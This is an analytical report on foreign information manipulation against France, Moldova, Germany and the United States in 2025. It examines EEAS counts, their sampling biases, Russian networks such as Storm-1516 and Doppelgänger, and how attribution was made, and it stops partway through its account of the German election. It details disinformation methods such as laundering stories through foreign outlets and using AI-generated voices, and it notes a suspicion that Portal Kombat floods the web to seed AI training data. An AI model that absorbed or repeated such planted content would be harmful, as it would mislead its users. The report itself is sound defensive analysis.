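# Foreign information manipulation against France, Moldova, Germany and the United States in 2025

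## What did the EEAS count, and where did the four countries rank?

Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the European Union's term for organised attempts by foreign actors to manipulate a country's public debate and politics. In its fourth annual threat report, published in March 2026, the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), counted 540 FIMI incidents in 2025 (EEAS, 2026). Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94, Germany with 71 and the United States with 51.

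Germany and Moldova elected new parliaments in 2025, but France and the United States held no national election, so elections explain at most part of the list. According to the EEAS, specific events, including votes, breaking news, summits, court rulings and protests, set off nearly half of the year's incidents. Moldova, a candidate for EU membership, is far smaller than the other three countries, with fewer than three million inhabitants.

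The EEAS has worked on foreign information manipulation since 2015, when EU member states asked it to address Russian disinformation campaigns connected with Russia's aggression against Ukraine, according to its web page *Information Integrity and Countering Foreign Information Manipulation & Interference (FIMI)*. That origin still affects which actors and regions its analysts watch, and therefore the ranking.

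### What an incident is

The EEAS defines FIMI as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The actors may be states or non-state groups, including their proxies inside and outside their own territory.

A true story can meet the definition if hundreds of fake accounts push it together. A false rumour that one person passes on in good faith does not. The EEAS's *The threat landscape* explains that the service wants its analysts to look beyond misleading narratives to the manipulative behaviour of those who spread them.

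The EEAS counted incidents. An incident is an action by one or more actors who pursue a specific objective and intend to deceive. It consists of observables, which are single pieces of content such as a post, an article, an audio clip or a video, and techniques, which are ways of deceiving, such as cloning a newspaper's website. A channel is any website, social media account or blog that published or spread the content. Several related incidents can form a campaign. Analysts encode each incident in STIX, a data format from cyber security, so that other organisations can read and exchange the records.

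A forged map from 2025 illustrates the terms. The map, falsely attributed to the French Armed Forces, supposedly showed how countries supporting Ukraine planned to partition it as repayment for their financial aid. Each post with the map would be an observable, and each account that posted it would be a channel. The forgery and its distribution together would be an incident, which analysts could reasonably record under both Ukraine and France.

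For 2025 the EEAS recorded about 43,000 observables on 19 platforms and about 10,500 channels. That is roughly 80 observables per incident, but this average is a poor guide to any single incident. Incidents are not weighted, so a small forgery that nobody noticed adds as much to a country's total as an operation with a large audience. Not every video counts as a separate incident. Operation Overload, a Russia-aligned network, produced more than 700 videos in 2025, more than the number of incidents from all sources combined, so the analysts must have grouped many of these videos together or left some out.

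### The ranking

The table compares the 2025 counts with those in the EEAS's third threat report, which was published in March 2025 and covered 505 incidents. Each percentage is a country's count divided by the total number of incidents in the same period.

| Country | Incidents, 4 Nov 2023 to 4 Nov 2024 | Share of 505 | Incidents, 2025 | Share of 540 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 257 | 51% | 112 | 21% |
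| France | 152 | 30% | 107 | 20% |
| Moldova | 45 | 9% | 94 | 17% |
| Germany | 73 | 14% | 71 | 13% |
| United States | no figure | – | 51 | 9% |

The other ten of the fifteen most targeted countries in 2025 were the United Kingdom (36), Armenia (18), Poland (17), Belgium (16), Syria (15), Romania (14), Japan and Côte d'Ivoire (13 each), and Spain and Italy (11 each).

The counts for the top fifteen countries add up to 599, which is 59 more than the number of incidents, so the EEAS must have counted some incidents under two or more countries. The full overlap is larger, because the EEAS found more than 100 targeted countries in all. Even if each country outside the top fifteen had only one incident, the total would be at least 685, or about 1.27 countries per incident.

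A video that ridiculed the French president and the German chancellor together could appear in both national totals, so the countries' shares cannot be added together. The counts for France, Moldova, Germany and the United States sum to 323, which is 60% of the 540 incidents, but the number of separate incidents aimed at one or more of the four could be anywhere from 107 to 323. The published figures do not narrow this range.

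Some gaps in the ranking are also small. Five incidents separate Ukraine from France, so a few borderline decisions could have reversed their order. Germany has a firmer lead of 20 incidents over the United States, which leads the United Kingdom by 15.

A targeted country is the country an incident is directed against, whether or not its people see the content. The EEAS found that attacks on the leaders of Moldova and Armenia often appeared in Western European languages instead of Romanian, Armenian or Russian. It infers that the operators wanted to reach a wider European public and set it against the two governments. Ukraine is targeted in the same indirect way in Africa, where English and French content depicts it as an accomplice of local terrorist groups. The table therefore shows that 94 incidents targeted Moldova, but not how many of them Moldovan voters could have read.

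### What changed since 2024

Ukraine's count fell by 56% and France's by 30%, while Germany's barely changed and Moldova's more than doubled. Moldova held national votes in both periods, so its increase is not simply the difference between an election year and a quiet one. The earlier period ran just long enough to include the presidential election and the referendum on EU accession in autumn 2024. The later period included the parliamentary election, which the EEAS (2026) dates to 28 September 2025 in its June report on its own activities, although the threat report puts it in October.

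The fall in Ukraine's count is harder to interpret, because the war went on and the EEAS still describes Ukraine as the primary target, with every layer of the Russian apparatus working against it throughout the year. In the earlier report, the counts for Ukraine, France, Germany and Moldova sum to 527, more than the 505 incidents of that period, so some incidents were counted for more than one country. In 2025 the same four counts sum to 384, far below the total of 540 incidents. Operators may have spread their efforts over more countries or aimed more often at one country at a time. Analysts may also have assigned fewer targets to each incident than before, in which case part of the decline for Ukraine and France reflects a change in how incidents were counted. The published totals are compatible with any of these explanations.

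Germany's apparent stability is partly due to the dates of the two counts. The earlier period ended on 4 November 2024 and the later one began on 1 January 2025, so neither covers the last eight weeks of 2024, when the campaign for Germany's February 2025 election began. According to the EEAS, Russian operations against elections start months before the vote with attacks on the leading candidates, turn to domestic disputes during the campaign, and end with attempts to discredit the voting itself. The counts therefore miss much of the first stage in Germany, while the 2025 count includes nearly nine months of preparation for Moldova's September election. The figures of 71 and 94 cover unequal parts of an election campaign, and a full count for Germany would probably have been higher.

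The United States has no earlier figure in the table. *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations* (2025), the EEAS's public summary of the previous findings, gives worldwide totals without a breakdown by country. A comparison would have been useful because the earlier period covered almost the whole 2024 presidential campaign, ending one day before the vote. The EEAS reports that Russian campaigns shifted in 2025 from focusing on both the EU and the United States to concentrating more on Europe. This suggests that the American count fell, but a single year's figure of 51 incidents is not enough to confirm it.

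### Whom the EEAS held responsible

Attribution means naming the actor behind an incident or a network. Analysts can attribute on technical evidence, such as servers or registration details shared by several websites, and a government can attribute as a political act. The EEAS attributed 29% of the 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left the other 65% unattributed. The underlying chart appears to give 157 incidents to Russia, 31 to China, 4 to both and 348 to neither.

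These percentages are shares of all 540 incidents. Russia accounts for 29% of that total, but for more than 80% of the incidents with a named actor. *Europe's Awakening to the FIMI Challenge*, written by Konrad Szatters for China Observers, mistakenly gives 29% as Russia's share of the "attributable" incidents.

The EEAS reports that the unattributed 65% of incidents show signs of coordination with channels it has already tied to Russia or China, but it lacks proof of who runs and pays for the accounts and websites involved. It classes even Storm-1516, a Russian network that fabricates scandals about Western politicians, as "non-attributed" and merely aligned with Russia. The 29% is best read as a minimum for Russian activity within the sample. A maximum is harder to set, because signs of coordination can reflect anything from central direction to someone habitually reposting material they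 like.

The same caution applies to channels, which the EEAS sorts into four classes by how firmly it can link them to a state. The shares below refer to the roughly 3,000 channels that appeared most often in the incidents.

| Class of channel | Relation to the state | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | State bodies run it openly | Russia's foreign ministry | 2.5% |
| State-controlled | A media outlet under state control | TASS, RIA Novosti, Sputnik | 7% |
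| State-linked | Analysts have found a tie that the channel does not declare | War on Fakes | 4.5% |
| State-aligned | It acts in line with a state's operations, with no established tie | Anonymous Telegram channels | 86% |

The EEAS calls official and state-controlled channels overt, and state-linked and state-aligned channels covert. By that definition, about nine in ten of the most active channels are covert. The report gives the state-aligned share as 86% in one place and 91% in another. The higher figure would fit if it included the state-linked channels, although the accompanying text counts those as attributed. The five-point difference is about 150 channels and does not change the overall picture.

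The figures may understate China's activity because the EEAS builds incidents out of observables, a method that tends to miss what it calls transnational information suppression, in which a state uses threats and incentives to make critics abroad censor themselves. An article that its author was too frightened to publish, for example, leaves nothing to observe. This is a better reason to suspect an undercount than the one Szatters gives, that most of the infrastructure is covert, because that reasoning applies equally to Russia.

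### What the sample leaves out

The EEAS describes its data as "a selective, time-bound sample" and does not claim that the findings are exhaustive or representative. Its analysts do not cover all regions or languages, and they draw on strategic monitoring and open sources, including others' public reports. Each of these limits can raise or lower a country's rank.

The most obvious of them is how closely the EEAS watched each country. It monitored Moldova closely before the election. According to its activity report, it worked with Poland, Romania and the Netherlands, and the vote was also monitored by the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries share information on foreign threats to democracy. Analysts find more incidents when they look more closely, so some of the rise from 45 to 94 may come from that effort, though the EEAS had expected heavy interference and had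 good reason to look. Armenia, which ranks seventh with 18 incidents, also had a dedicated monitoring operation before its 2026 election.

France may rank high partly because of a similar effect. Its agency for exposing foreign digital interference, VIGINUM, shares an analytical framework with the EEAS and has published joint findings with it. The EEAS database relies partly on public reporting, so a country whose authorities investigate and publish a great deal supplies more material for it. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

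The ranking depends just as much on which actors the EEAS monitors. The EEAS says on its website that it monitors FIMI under an external mandate and concentrates on Russia and China. Its attribution figures have no category for any other state, although others are active. The EEAS's own list of the year's events includes a joint statement that the G7 mechanism issued in September 2025 on transnational repression and other malign activities by Iran. The table in effect ranks the targets of Russia, China and the channels associated with them, so a country that attracts Iranian operations will rank lower than it would in a count of all foreign interference.

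Some observers object to this focus. In November 2026, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers and researchers, published a commentary titled *The greatest threat to European information integrity is coming from the U.S.*, which also names the European far right as a threat. The EEAS data cannot show whether that judgement is right, because the definition of foreign interference excludes domestic parties unless they act as proxies for a foreign actor, and the United States appears in these figures only as a target.

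The data also come mostly from X (formerly Twitter), which accounted for 88% of the observables in 2025. The EEAS says this is partly because X has networks of fake accounts and new ones are easy to create, and partly because researchers can get data from X more easily than from most of its competitors. Telegram is more popular in Ukraine and Eastern Europe, and Operation Overload, for example, posts its Western European material on X and most of its Eastern European material on Telegram. Incidents against France and Germany are therefore probably easier to find than incidents in Romanian or Russian.

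The EEAS count misses much of the activity on TikTok and on websites. In September 2025 TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that were active around the Moldovan election, more than all the channels the EEAS recorded worldwide that year. In Czechia, hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts spread pro-Kremlin messages before the parliamentary election, but Czechia is not among the fifteen most targeted countries. Portal Kombat, a Russia-aligned network of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin material in many languages, put out about 10,000 articles a day, so less than a week of its output would exceed the 43,000 observables in the whole data set.

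These biases affect the countries' counts differently. Close monitoring raised Moldova's count, while the weight of X lowered it. The United States lies outside the regions for which the EEAS describes special monitoring, but the prominence of English-language posts on X raised its count. It is reasonable to accept that all four countries were frequent targets of Russian and Russia-aligned operations, because gaps of this kind lead to missed incidents, not false ones. The exact order is less reliable, as is any ratio between two countries, such as the finding that France had 1.5 times as many incidents as Germany.

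### Did attacks become more frequent?

The EEAS writes that attacks in 2025 "increased in frequency and intensity" and became more sophisticated. Its incident totals are weak evidence of that increase. They rose from 505 to 540, or 7%, between two periods of almost equal length. The size of the sample depends on languages, staff and access to data, so the total could easily have risen this much without any change in what Russia or China did.

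Other totals fell. The EEAS reported at least 38,000 accounts on at least 25 platforms and 322 targeted organisations for the earlier period, compared with 10,500 channels on 19 platforms and around 200 organisations for 2025. The number of targeted countries rose from 90 to more than 100, and incidents involving AI tools rose from 41 to 147. The 72% drop in recorded channels does not look like escalation, but it does not prove that operations were scaled back either. Disposable fake accounts make up much of an operation, and if analysts collect fewer of them, or a platform removes them before anyone logs them, the total falls even though the operation continues.

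Earlier figures weaken the claim further. The second threat report (EEAS, 2024) drew on 750 incidents between 1 December 2022 and 30 November 2023, and the 2025 total is 28% lower. The reporting periods do not line up neatly either, since the second and third reports share most of November 2023 and the third and fourth leave eight weeks uncovered. Taken at face value, the three totals of 750, 505 and 540 would mean that foreign manipulation fell by a third and then rose slightly. Few people who study the subject would accept that, and the EEAS warns that its sample is not representative, so the totals cannot establish either the fall or the rise.

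## Which networks made the content, and who runs them?

In 2025 a handful of long-running operations, each with its own methods, accounts and websites, put out false stories about all four countries. The EEAS and the French agency VIGINUM call such an operation an information manipulation set, or simply a network. The term covers the tools, habits and resources that analysts presume belong to one actor. Analysts can therefore recognise a network's work before they know who runs it.

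The table lists six networks, with the EEAS's findings for 2025 and its position on who operates them.

| Network | What it makes | Output in 2025 | Operator, according to the EEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516 | Fabricated scandals, in videos and on fake news sites | Nearly double that of 2024; 453 sites | Unattributed, aligned with Russia |
| Operation Overload (Matryoshka) | Short videos that impersonate media and institutions | Over 700 videos, up to 20 a day | Unattributed, aligned with Russia |
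| Doppelgänger | Copies of real newspapers' websites | Stable or slightly lower | The Russian firms Social Design Agency and Struktura |
| RRN/Media Brands | Invented news outlets | About 15 articles a week on some five sites | Social Design Agency |
| Portal Kombat (Pravda network) | Republished pro-Kremlin material | About 10,000 articles a day on 101 sites | Aligned with Russia |
| Spamouflage | State messaging and attacks on dissidents | No total | Aligned with China |

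### How Storm-1516 builds a story

Storm-1516 is the only one of these networks that, in the EEAS's judgement, drew genuine engagement and entered public debate. Researchers at Clemson University identified it in December 2023, according to the Italian fact-checkers Facta (*Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate*, 2025), and Microsoft later named it. The most detailed account of its methods is *Rapport Storm 1516*, which VIGINUM released in May 2025 through its parent body, France's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN). The report covers 77 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025. Only the last twelve date from 2025, so it is a better guide to the network's methods than to its activity that year.

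A fabricated sexual allegation against Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, followed the typical course. On 29 July 2024, a throwaway YouTube account posted a video that placed the supposed events in Nigeria. The next day, a site called Nigerian Daily Post published the allegation as news. From 31 July, other accounts spread it in posts that drew on that article, so the story would have seemed to German readers to come from reporters in Nigeria.

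The operators start with an accusation and then fabricate evidence for it. They have forged invoices, press articles and entries in public registers, and since at least February 2024 they have used AI-generated voices and faces. VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of the operations they recruited people to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or act in a staged scene. The same French-speaking man appeared in three operations, twice in Paris and once in the ski resort of Courchevel. A woman posing as an employee of Cartier in New York claimed that Ukraine's first lady had spent over a million dollars there. The woman was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The actors generally read out a prepared text, and in most of the videos they have a strong Eastern European accent.

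In 45 of the 77 operations, a throwaway account posted the content first. Three YouTube accounts that launched stories in September 2023 were all created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them from one supplier. The operators invented biographies for some of the throwaway accounts. The account of "Jules Vincent", supposedly a freelance environmental journalist, posted about ecology for twelve days, in sometimes shaky French, before publishing a video alleging that Volodymyr Zelensky and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine.

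Since March 2024 the operators have turned more often to people who already have an audience, and VIGINUM thinks the operators pay them. The owner of one pro-Trump account on X admitted receiving $100 for posting a video of Haitians supposedly voting illegally in the American election. The money came from Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist who has lived in the Russian consulate in Sydney since 2022.

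Laundering is the step that most distinguishes Storm-1516, and VIGINUM confirmed it in at least half of the operations. The operators write an article based on the video and place it with a news outlet abroad, usually in Africa or the Middle East. Later posts can then cite the outlet instead of an anonymous account. At least seven of these articles carried a label such as "sponsored". One outlet, *The South African*, acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about 620 euros to publish a false story that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. After fact-checkers expose a story, the outlets often delete the article, which removes part of the evidence.

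Next, the operators amplify the story. They have copied a single story to more than a hundred fake news sites at once and planted comments under articles on the websites of Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and other popular outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted at least 194 fake reader profiles used to post these comments. A circle of pro-Russian influencers then repeats the story in several languages.

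If this works, people with no connection to the operators pick the story up. Russian embassies and state media have done so, and so have Western politicians. Facta notes that J. D. Vance, then a senator, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House of Representatives, repeated the false claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts. VIGINUM considers most of this last stage opportunistic but does not rule out that the operators prompted some of it.

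### What changed in 2025, and where the network ends

According to the EEAS, Storm-1516 gained five new networks of websites in 2025, for German, American, French, Moldovan and general audiences. The networks show that the operators put separate effort into each of the four countries, which were also the most targeted after Ukraine. This overlap does not independently confirm the ranking, because the EEAS's analysts recorded both the sites and the incidents.

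Most of the 453 sites are invented news outlets. Others imitate real media, and a few pose as the pages of political campaigns or government bodies. The operators also began to publish texts by outside contributors and to shoot footage on location, including scenes of polling stations for the Moldovan campaign. They may prepare a false byline in advance to make it credible. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (*The Economist*, April 2026) reports that a fake story about Emmanuel Macron appeared under the name and photograph of a real journalist, to whom the operators had already attributed 91 fake articles.

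The EEAS says that the operators moved in 2025 from Telegram channels to a network of contracted influencers. From March 2024, VIGINUM had already seen growing use of accounts it believed were paid, so the change in 2025 was that the operators relied on them more heavily. Alliance4Europe's *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, a study of the German election campaign, found influencers who spread both Storm-1516's stories and those of the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a self-styled human rights group that the late Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. Alliance4Europe thought coincidence unlikely, but could not determine from open sources whether anyone had paid the influencers.

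The EEAS treats CopyCop as another name for Storm-1516, but VIGINUM regards it as a separate network of fake news sites that has become an integral part of Storm-1516's operations. The sites are filled mainly with press articles reworded by AI tools. In at least 18 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a CopyCop site or account, and in nearly all the others, CopyCop sites repeated it later. By 25 March 2025, VIGINUM had linked 293 sites to CopyCop, some of them defunct and the oldest dating from 2017.

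Other Russian actors use the same sites. The Foundation to Battle Injustice publishes some of its "investigations" there, and so does Inforos, a news agency with public ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. If CopyCop and Storm-1516 are separate, whoever runs the sites may therefore only be a supplier with several customers. If they are two names for one operation, that person runs all of it.

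### The networks that rely on volume

Operation Overload's operators make short videos with the logo of a real broadcaster, newspaper or institution, and post them directly rather than slowly laundering them. They use two groups of fake accounts on X and Bluesky: "seeder" accounts post the videos, and "amplifier" accounts reshare them. For example, fake reports imitated BFM TV, RTL, *Le Monde*, NewsGuard and Euronews before France's local elections in March 2026, VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told Pédech (2026) in *Ingérences numériques étrangères*.

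The operators follow the news closely. They released videos about smaller events a few days beforehand or within 24 to 48 hours afterwards, but began releasing videos about the Moldovan election months ahead. Nearly half of the impersonation videos of 2025 were about Moldova or Armenia. France and Germany remained targets, but their share of the output fell.

Hardly anyone outside the network reshares these videos. Dhiver thinks the operators keep making them to get people talking about the operation itself, not really to convince anyone, because such talk unsettles public debate and makes it harder to tell true from false. She says the same of Storm-1516. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, because any public warning about the videos would count as a success for the operators.

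Doppelgänger's operators copy the look of real news websites, such as those of *Der Spiegel*, *Die Welt* and *Le Point*, and put the copies at addresses that differ slightly from the genuine ones. Fake accounts on X then promote the articles. In 2025 the operators set up fewer such addresses and apparently stopped using this method on Meta's platforms. Unlike Overload's operators, they did not increase production after major events. They also began targeting Hebrew speakers.

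Media Brands belongs to the same firm, the Social Design Agency, but its operators invent outlets instead of copying real ones. The most productive is RRN, which adopted the name Researchers and Reporters Network in December. AI tools generate many of the articles, and people affiliated with the Moscow State Institute of International Relations write others. Some of the content disparaged Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the election, although the sites addressed readers in other countries.

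Doppelgänger and Media Brands are the only Russian networks in the table for which the EEAS names an operator, but naming a contractor does not establish who commissioned the work or chose the targets. In March 2024, Storm-1516's operators tried to confuse the matter further by spreading a story that the US State Department ran Doppelgänger with help from exiled Russian opposition figures.

Portal Kombat's sites pose as news aggregators, and each republishes about a hundred articles a day on average. At the end of 2024, the operators registered 26 new subdomains for specific countries and regions, including the Basque Country and Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The EEAS doubts that the sites reach these communities and suspects that they publish so much partly to get their text into the training data of AI models. VIGINUM found that Portal Kombat had also relayed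 at least 15 of the 77 Storm-1516 operations, drawing on intermediaries such as News Front, a site that the US government has tied to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

Spamouflage uses clusters of accounts, some hijacked, on more than 50 platforms. In one common pattern, accounts posing as a Chinese dissident post a video or picture with false allegations. Other accounts reply to government bodies with this material. Another cluster then replies with a screenshot of the original post and calls for action against the dissident who supposedly wrote it. In 2025, for instance, an AI-assisted video showed a dissident accusing the Spanish government and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders of corruption. Such forgeries mainly harm the dissident, who appears to have slandered people who might otherwise help.

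### What shared tools can prove

The EEAS found one network of bots on X that boosted both Overload and Spamouflage, though neither operation normally gets much support from accounts beyond its own. The bots also seemed to work through a list of posts, with no sign that anyone had chosen the posts out of interest. The EEAS infers that the bots were for hire and that different customers had contracted them. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of an alliance between Moscow and Beijing, since unrelated customers can hire the same bots.

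Russian networks share channels too. In January 2026, the accounts that usually spread Storm-1516's stories promoted what amounted to an advertisement for the Geran-2, a Russian attack drone. *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, by the open-source researchers of gnidaproject, traced the video to a Telegram channel called "Stalin's falcons", where it had appeared a day earlier. If the same influencers serve more than one purpose, a post by one of them is not enough to show whose story it is.

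VIGINUM concludes that Storm-1516 must have coordinated two operations with Project Lakhta, Prigozhin's influence organisation, better known as the Internet Research Agency. On 20 October 2023 someone registered a website about the supposed presence in France of Azov, a Ukrainian military unit. VIGINUM attributes the site to Project Lakhta with high confidence. Ten days after the registration, Storm-1516 released a video with the false testimony of an Algerian who said he had joined Azov, apparently to draw attention to the site. The same thing happened that December with a fake Ukrainian website promoting gender transition. The timing is stronger evidence of coordination than shared accounts, because Storm-1516 prepared content to fit websites that had only just been created.

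### Who is behind Storm-1516?

The best-documented figure is John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who has lived in Russia since 2016. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop sites, and has technical evidence. A fake French news site that launched a Storm-1516 story in May 2024 shared an IP address with at least eleven other sites linked to Dougan, one of which promoted his own business. Several research groups had independently documented his ties to CopyCop. VIGINUM says only that he may also help produce the stories.

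In December 2025, the month the EU sanctioned him, Dougan received a Russian state medal, ostensibly for his "fight in the information war", according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The award makes it unlikely that his websites are just a private hobby, though it does not show who gives him instructions.

The evidence on funding and direction comes largely from intelligence services. In October 2024 *The Washington Post* described more than 150 pages of documents, obtained from a European service, about Dougan and two other men. Valery Korovin directs the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that the ultranationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin founded in the early 2000s. Yury Khoroshenky is allegedly an officer of GRU Unit 29155, which has a history of sabotage and attempted assassinations. According to the documents,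 Khoroshenky paid Dougan from April 2022 and regularly met him and Korovin. Gnidaproject's researchers write in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that they were very sceptical of the think tank's involvement until they read the *Post* article.

The US Treasury sanctioned Korovin and his think tank on 31 December 2024. The Treasury said the think tank, with the GRU's support, had directed and subsidised deepfakes and false stories about candidates in the American election.

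VIGINUM then used open sources to check what it could. The think tank had the same Moscow office address as several organisations close to Dugin, and Dougan had appeared in videos shot there. The programme of an October 2022 conference listed Dougan, Korovin and a "Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshyovsky", described as the think tank's deputy director. Leaked personal data listed the address of the GRU's headquarters for a similarly named Yury Timofeyevich Khoroshenky. Investigative journalists have identified other GRU officers through the same address.

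These findings make it likely that the men knew each other and that one of them was connected to the GRU, but they do not show that he approved or paid for any particular story. VIGINUM wrote that it could not confirm the direct involvement of Khoroshenky, his unit or the think tank. It also left open how the participants divided the work of inventing stories, making the content and organising its distribution.

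Other evidence points to Prigozhin's former staff. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, perhaps run by the agency's veterans from St Petersburg. At least 17 of the media outlets that laundered Storm-1516's stories had previously done the same for Project Lakhta, and the influencers who repeat the stories often have links to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. VIGINUM suggests that parts of Prigozhin's apparatus went to work for Storm-1516 after his death. But the network cannot have begun that way, because its first known operation dates from 20 August 2023, three days before his plane crashed. That date fits better with an origin in the turmoil after his mutiny that June.

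This account is compatible with the one that points to the GRU, since experienced staff could have found a new sponsor. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) lists Microsoft, the US Treasury and VIGINUM among the sources that tie Storm-1516 to Russian actors. These sources are not fully independent, because VIGINUM drew on the Treasury's announcement and the *Washington Post* documents as well as its own research. Outsiders cannot tell how far the Treasury relied on the same intelligence.

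### What France and Germany attributed

VIGINUM's study is a technical attribution, which analyses the method used. The French state may then make a political attribution by naming a foreign power, as an official explained at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale. Open-source methods limit how far the technical work can go. VIGINUM had traced one network to Israel, but Dhiver said in Pédech's interview that her agency could not get as far as a possible sponsor with these methods.

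France politically attributed Storm-1516 to Russia on 6 May 2025, the day VIGINUM's study appeared. In *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), the French Foreign Ministry said the group was "created by Russia as part of its information war". As evidence, it wrote that the group was "reportedly" linked to people in Russia, some of them close to the government, and that this "suggests" close ties with the state's propaganda machine. It named no agency or individual. This evidence is more tentative than the accusation, although the government may also have had intelligence that it did not publish.

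On 12 December 2025, a German Foreign Ministry spokesman said the government could "now state definitively" that Russia had used Storm-1516 to try to influence the parliamentary election in February, according to The Moscow Times' *Germany blames Russia for cyberattack on air safety, election interference* (2025). He said reliable information showed that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise was behind the campaign and had the support of Russian military intelligence, according to commonspace.eu's *Germany accuses Russia of cyberattacks and disinformation campaign*. The government also named the Double-Headed Eagle movement.

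The spokesman presented this together with a separate case, a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024. He said that the GRU itself was responsible for the cyberattack, but he placed a think tank between the GRU and the Storm-1516 campaign. Some reports blurred this distinction. For example, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports that German investigators believe the GRU tried to destabilise the election through Storm-1516.

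The spokesman's description of the methods (fake investigations, deepfakes, sham news sites and invented witnesses) matches VIGINUM's, and anyone can check it against the archived posts. The claim about the chain of command rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot examine. The German investigative outlet Correctiv had already linked Storm-1516 to Dougan, the Internet Research Agency and the GRU in January 2025, before the election, as EDMO reported at the time.

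Germany's procedure also has weaknesses. heise online's *Taming the Problem Bear* says the authorities first reconstruct what happened, then work out the aim, and finally try to establish which state is responsible. Government sources told the outlet that officials have no fixed system for sharing information and often decide case by case what to share with whom. This makes it harder to know which agencies tested the finding about Storm-1516, though it does not make the finding wrong.

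Russia denies the accusation. The German Foreign Ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev, on the day of the announcement, and he "categorically rejected" the claim that Russian state agencies had taken part in the cyberattack or tried to influence the election, the state news agency TASS (2025) reported. The embassy's statement called the German findings "allegedly proven". The denial does little to weaken the technical evidence that Dougan's websites were run from Russia, whether or not an official ordered it. On the GRU's role, the public has to weigh one government's claim against another's, although the American sanctions and the leaked documents support the German claim.

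Three months after the German announcement, the EU's own analysts still left Storm-1516 unattributed. Later accounts are more specific. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), two European intelligence officials told Bloomberg that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Vladimir Putin's administration, directs Russia's information war against the West. Ukrainian intelligence says that Unit 29155 paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools, and that Khoroshenky coordinates the network. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is the network's main target, so it has unusually good reason to investigate but also a stake in the findings.

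VIGINUM's position may also have changed. The *Economist* reported in April 2026 that the agency believes the GRU runs Storm-1516, which is more than VIGINUM would confirm in May 2025. But in her interview two months later, Dhiver called the network only "pro-Russian". Either VIGINUM has unpublished evidence, or the magazine simplified a more cautious assessment.

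## What happened around the German election of February 2025?

On 6 November 2024, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced the end of Germany's governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals (FDP). The parliamentary election, due in September 2025, was brought forward to 23 February. Friedrich Merz's conservatives (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) won. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) came second with its best result so far, as Khera (2025) reported for the news agency AFP.

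Storm-1516, Operation Overload and Doppelgänger all targeted the election campaign, according to the *Country Report* (2025) by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and its partners. Their stories favoured the AfD and the BSW, a new party led by the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht. According to ISD, Russia favoured these parties because it wanted to weaken German support for Ukraine and hoped for a government that would restore normal relations, including gas sales.

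### Did the campaign follow the usual Russian pattern?

The EEAS divides Russian operations against elections into three stages, aimed first at leaders, then at domestic disputes and finally at the vote itself. Smears of leaders usually allege corruption, repression, poor health or obedience to Brussels. In the second stage, operators also attack state institutions, and in the third they encourage people not to vote.

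The EEAS says that in Germany the operators first attacked Scholz, Merz and the Green candidate, Robert Habeck. It says they also exploited disputes over immigration, the economy and energy, and late in the campaign targeted the vote with false warnings of terrorist attacks. The dates of the main fakes provide a rough test of this account.

| Date | Event | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | A fake German news site carries Storm-1516's sexual allegation against the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock | Leaders |
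| 5 November | A deepfake accuses the FDP politician Marcus Faber of being a Russian agent | Leaders |
| 6 November | The coalition collapses | – |
| Early December | A video accuses Habeck of abuse | Leaders |
| 19 December | A fake news site reports that 1.9 million Kenyan workers are coming | Domestic disputes |
| 28 December to 5 January | Doppelgänger accounts publish 288 posts stoking fear of economic ruin | Domestic disputes |
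| 27 to 30 January 2025 | Overload releases 19 videos about the election | The vote, leaders |
| 30 January | A fake news site accuses Habeck of helping to steal paintings | Leaders |
| 18 to 20 February | Videos of forged ballots appear | The vote |

The themes began in the order the EEAS describes, but the attacks on leaders never stopped. The story about the paintings came out 24 days before the vote, in the same week as a burst of terror warnings. The stages therefore overlap heavily and show when operators added each theme. The pattern also involves a long build-up, which an early election did not allow. When the story about Baerbock appeared on a German site in August 2024, the next election was not due for more than a year, so that smear cannot have been the start of a plan for February.

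The EEAS adds that Russia first tries to strengthen its own media in the target country. In Germany, at least one such step came as late as January 2025, when RT DE, the German service of the Russian state broadcaster that the EU has banned, opened a new X account, according to ISD.

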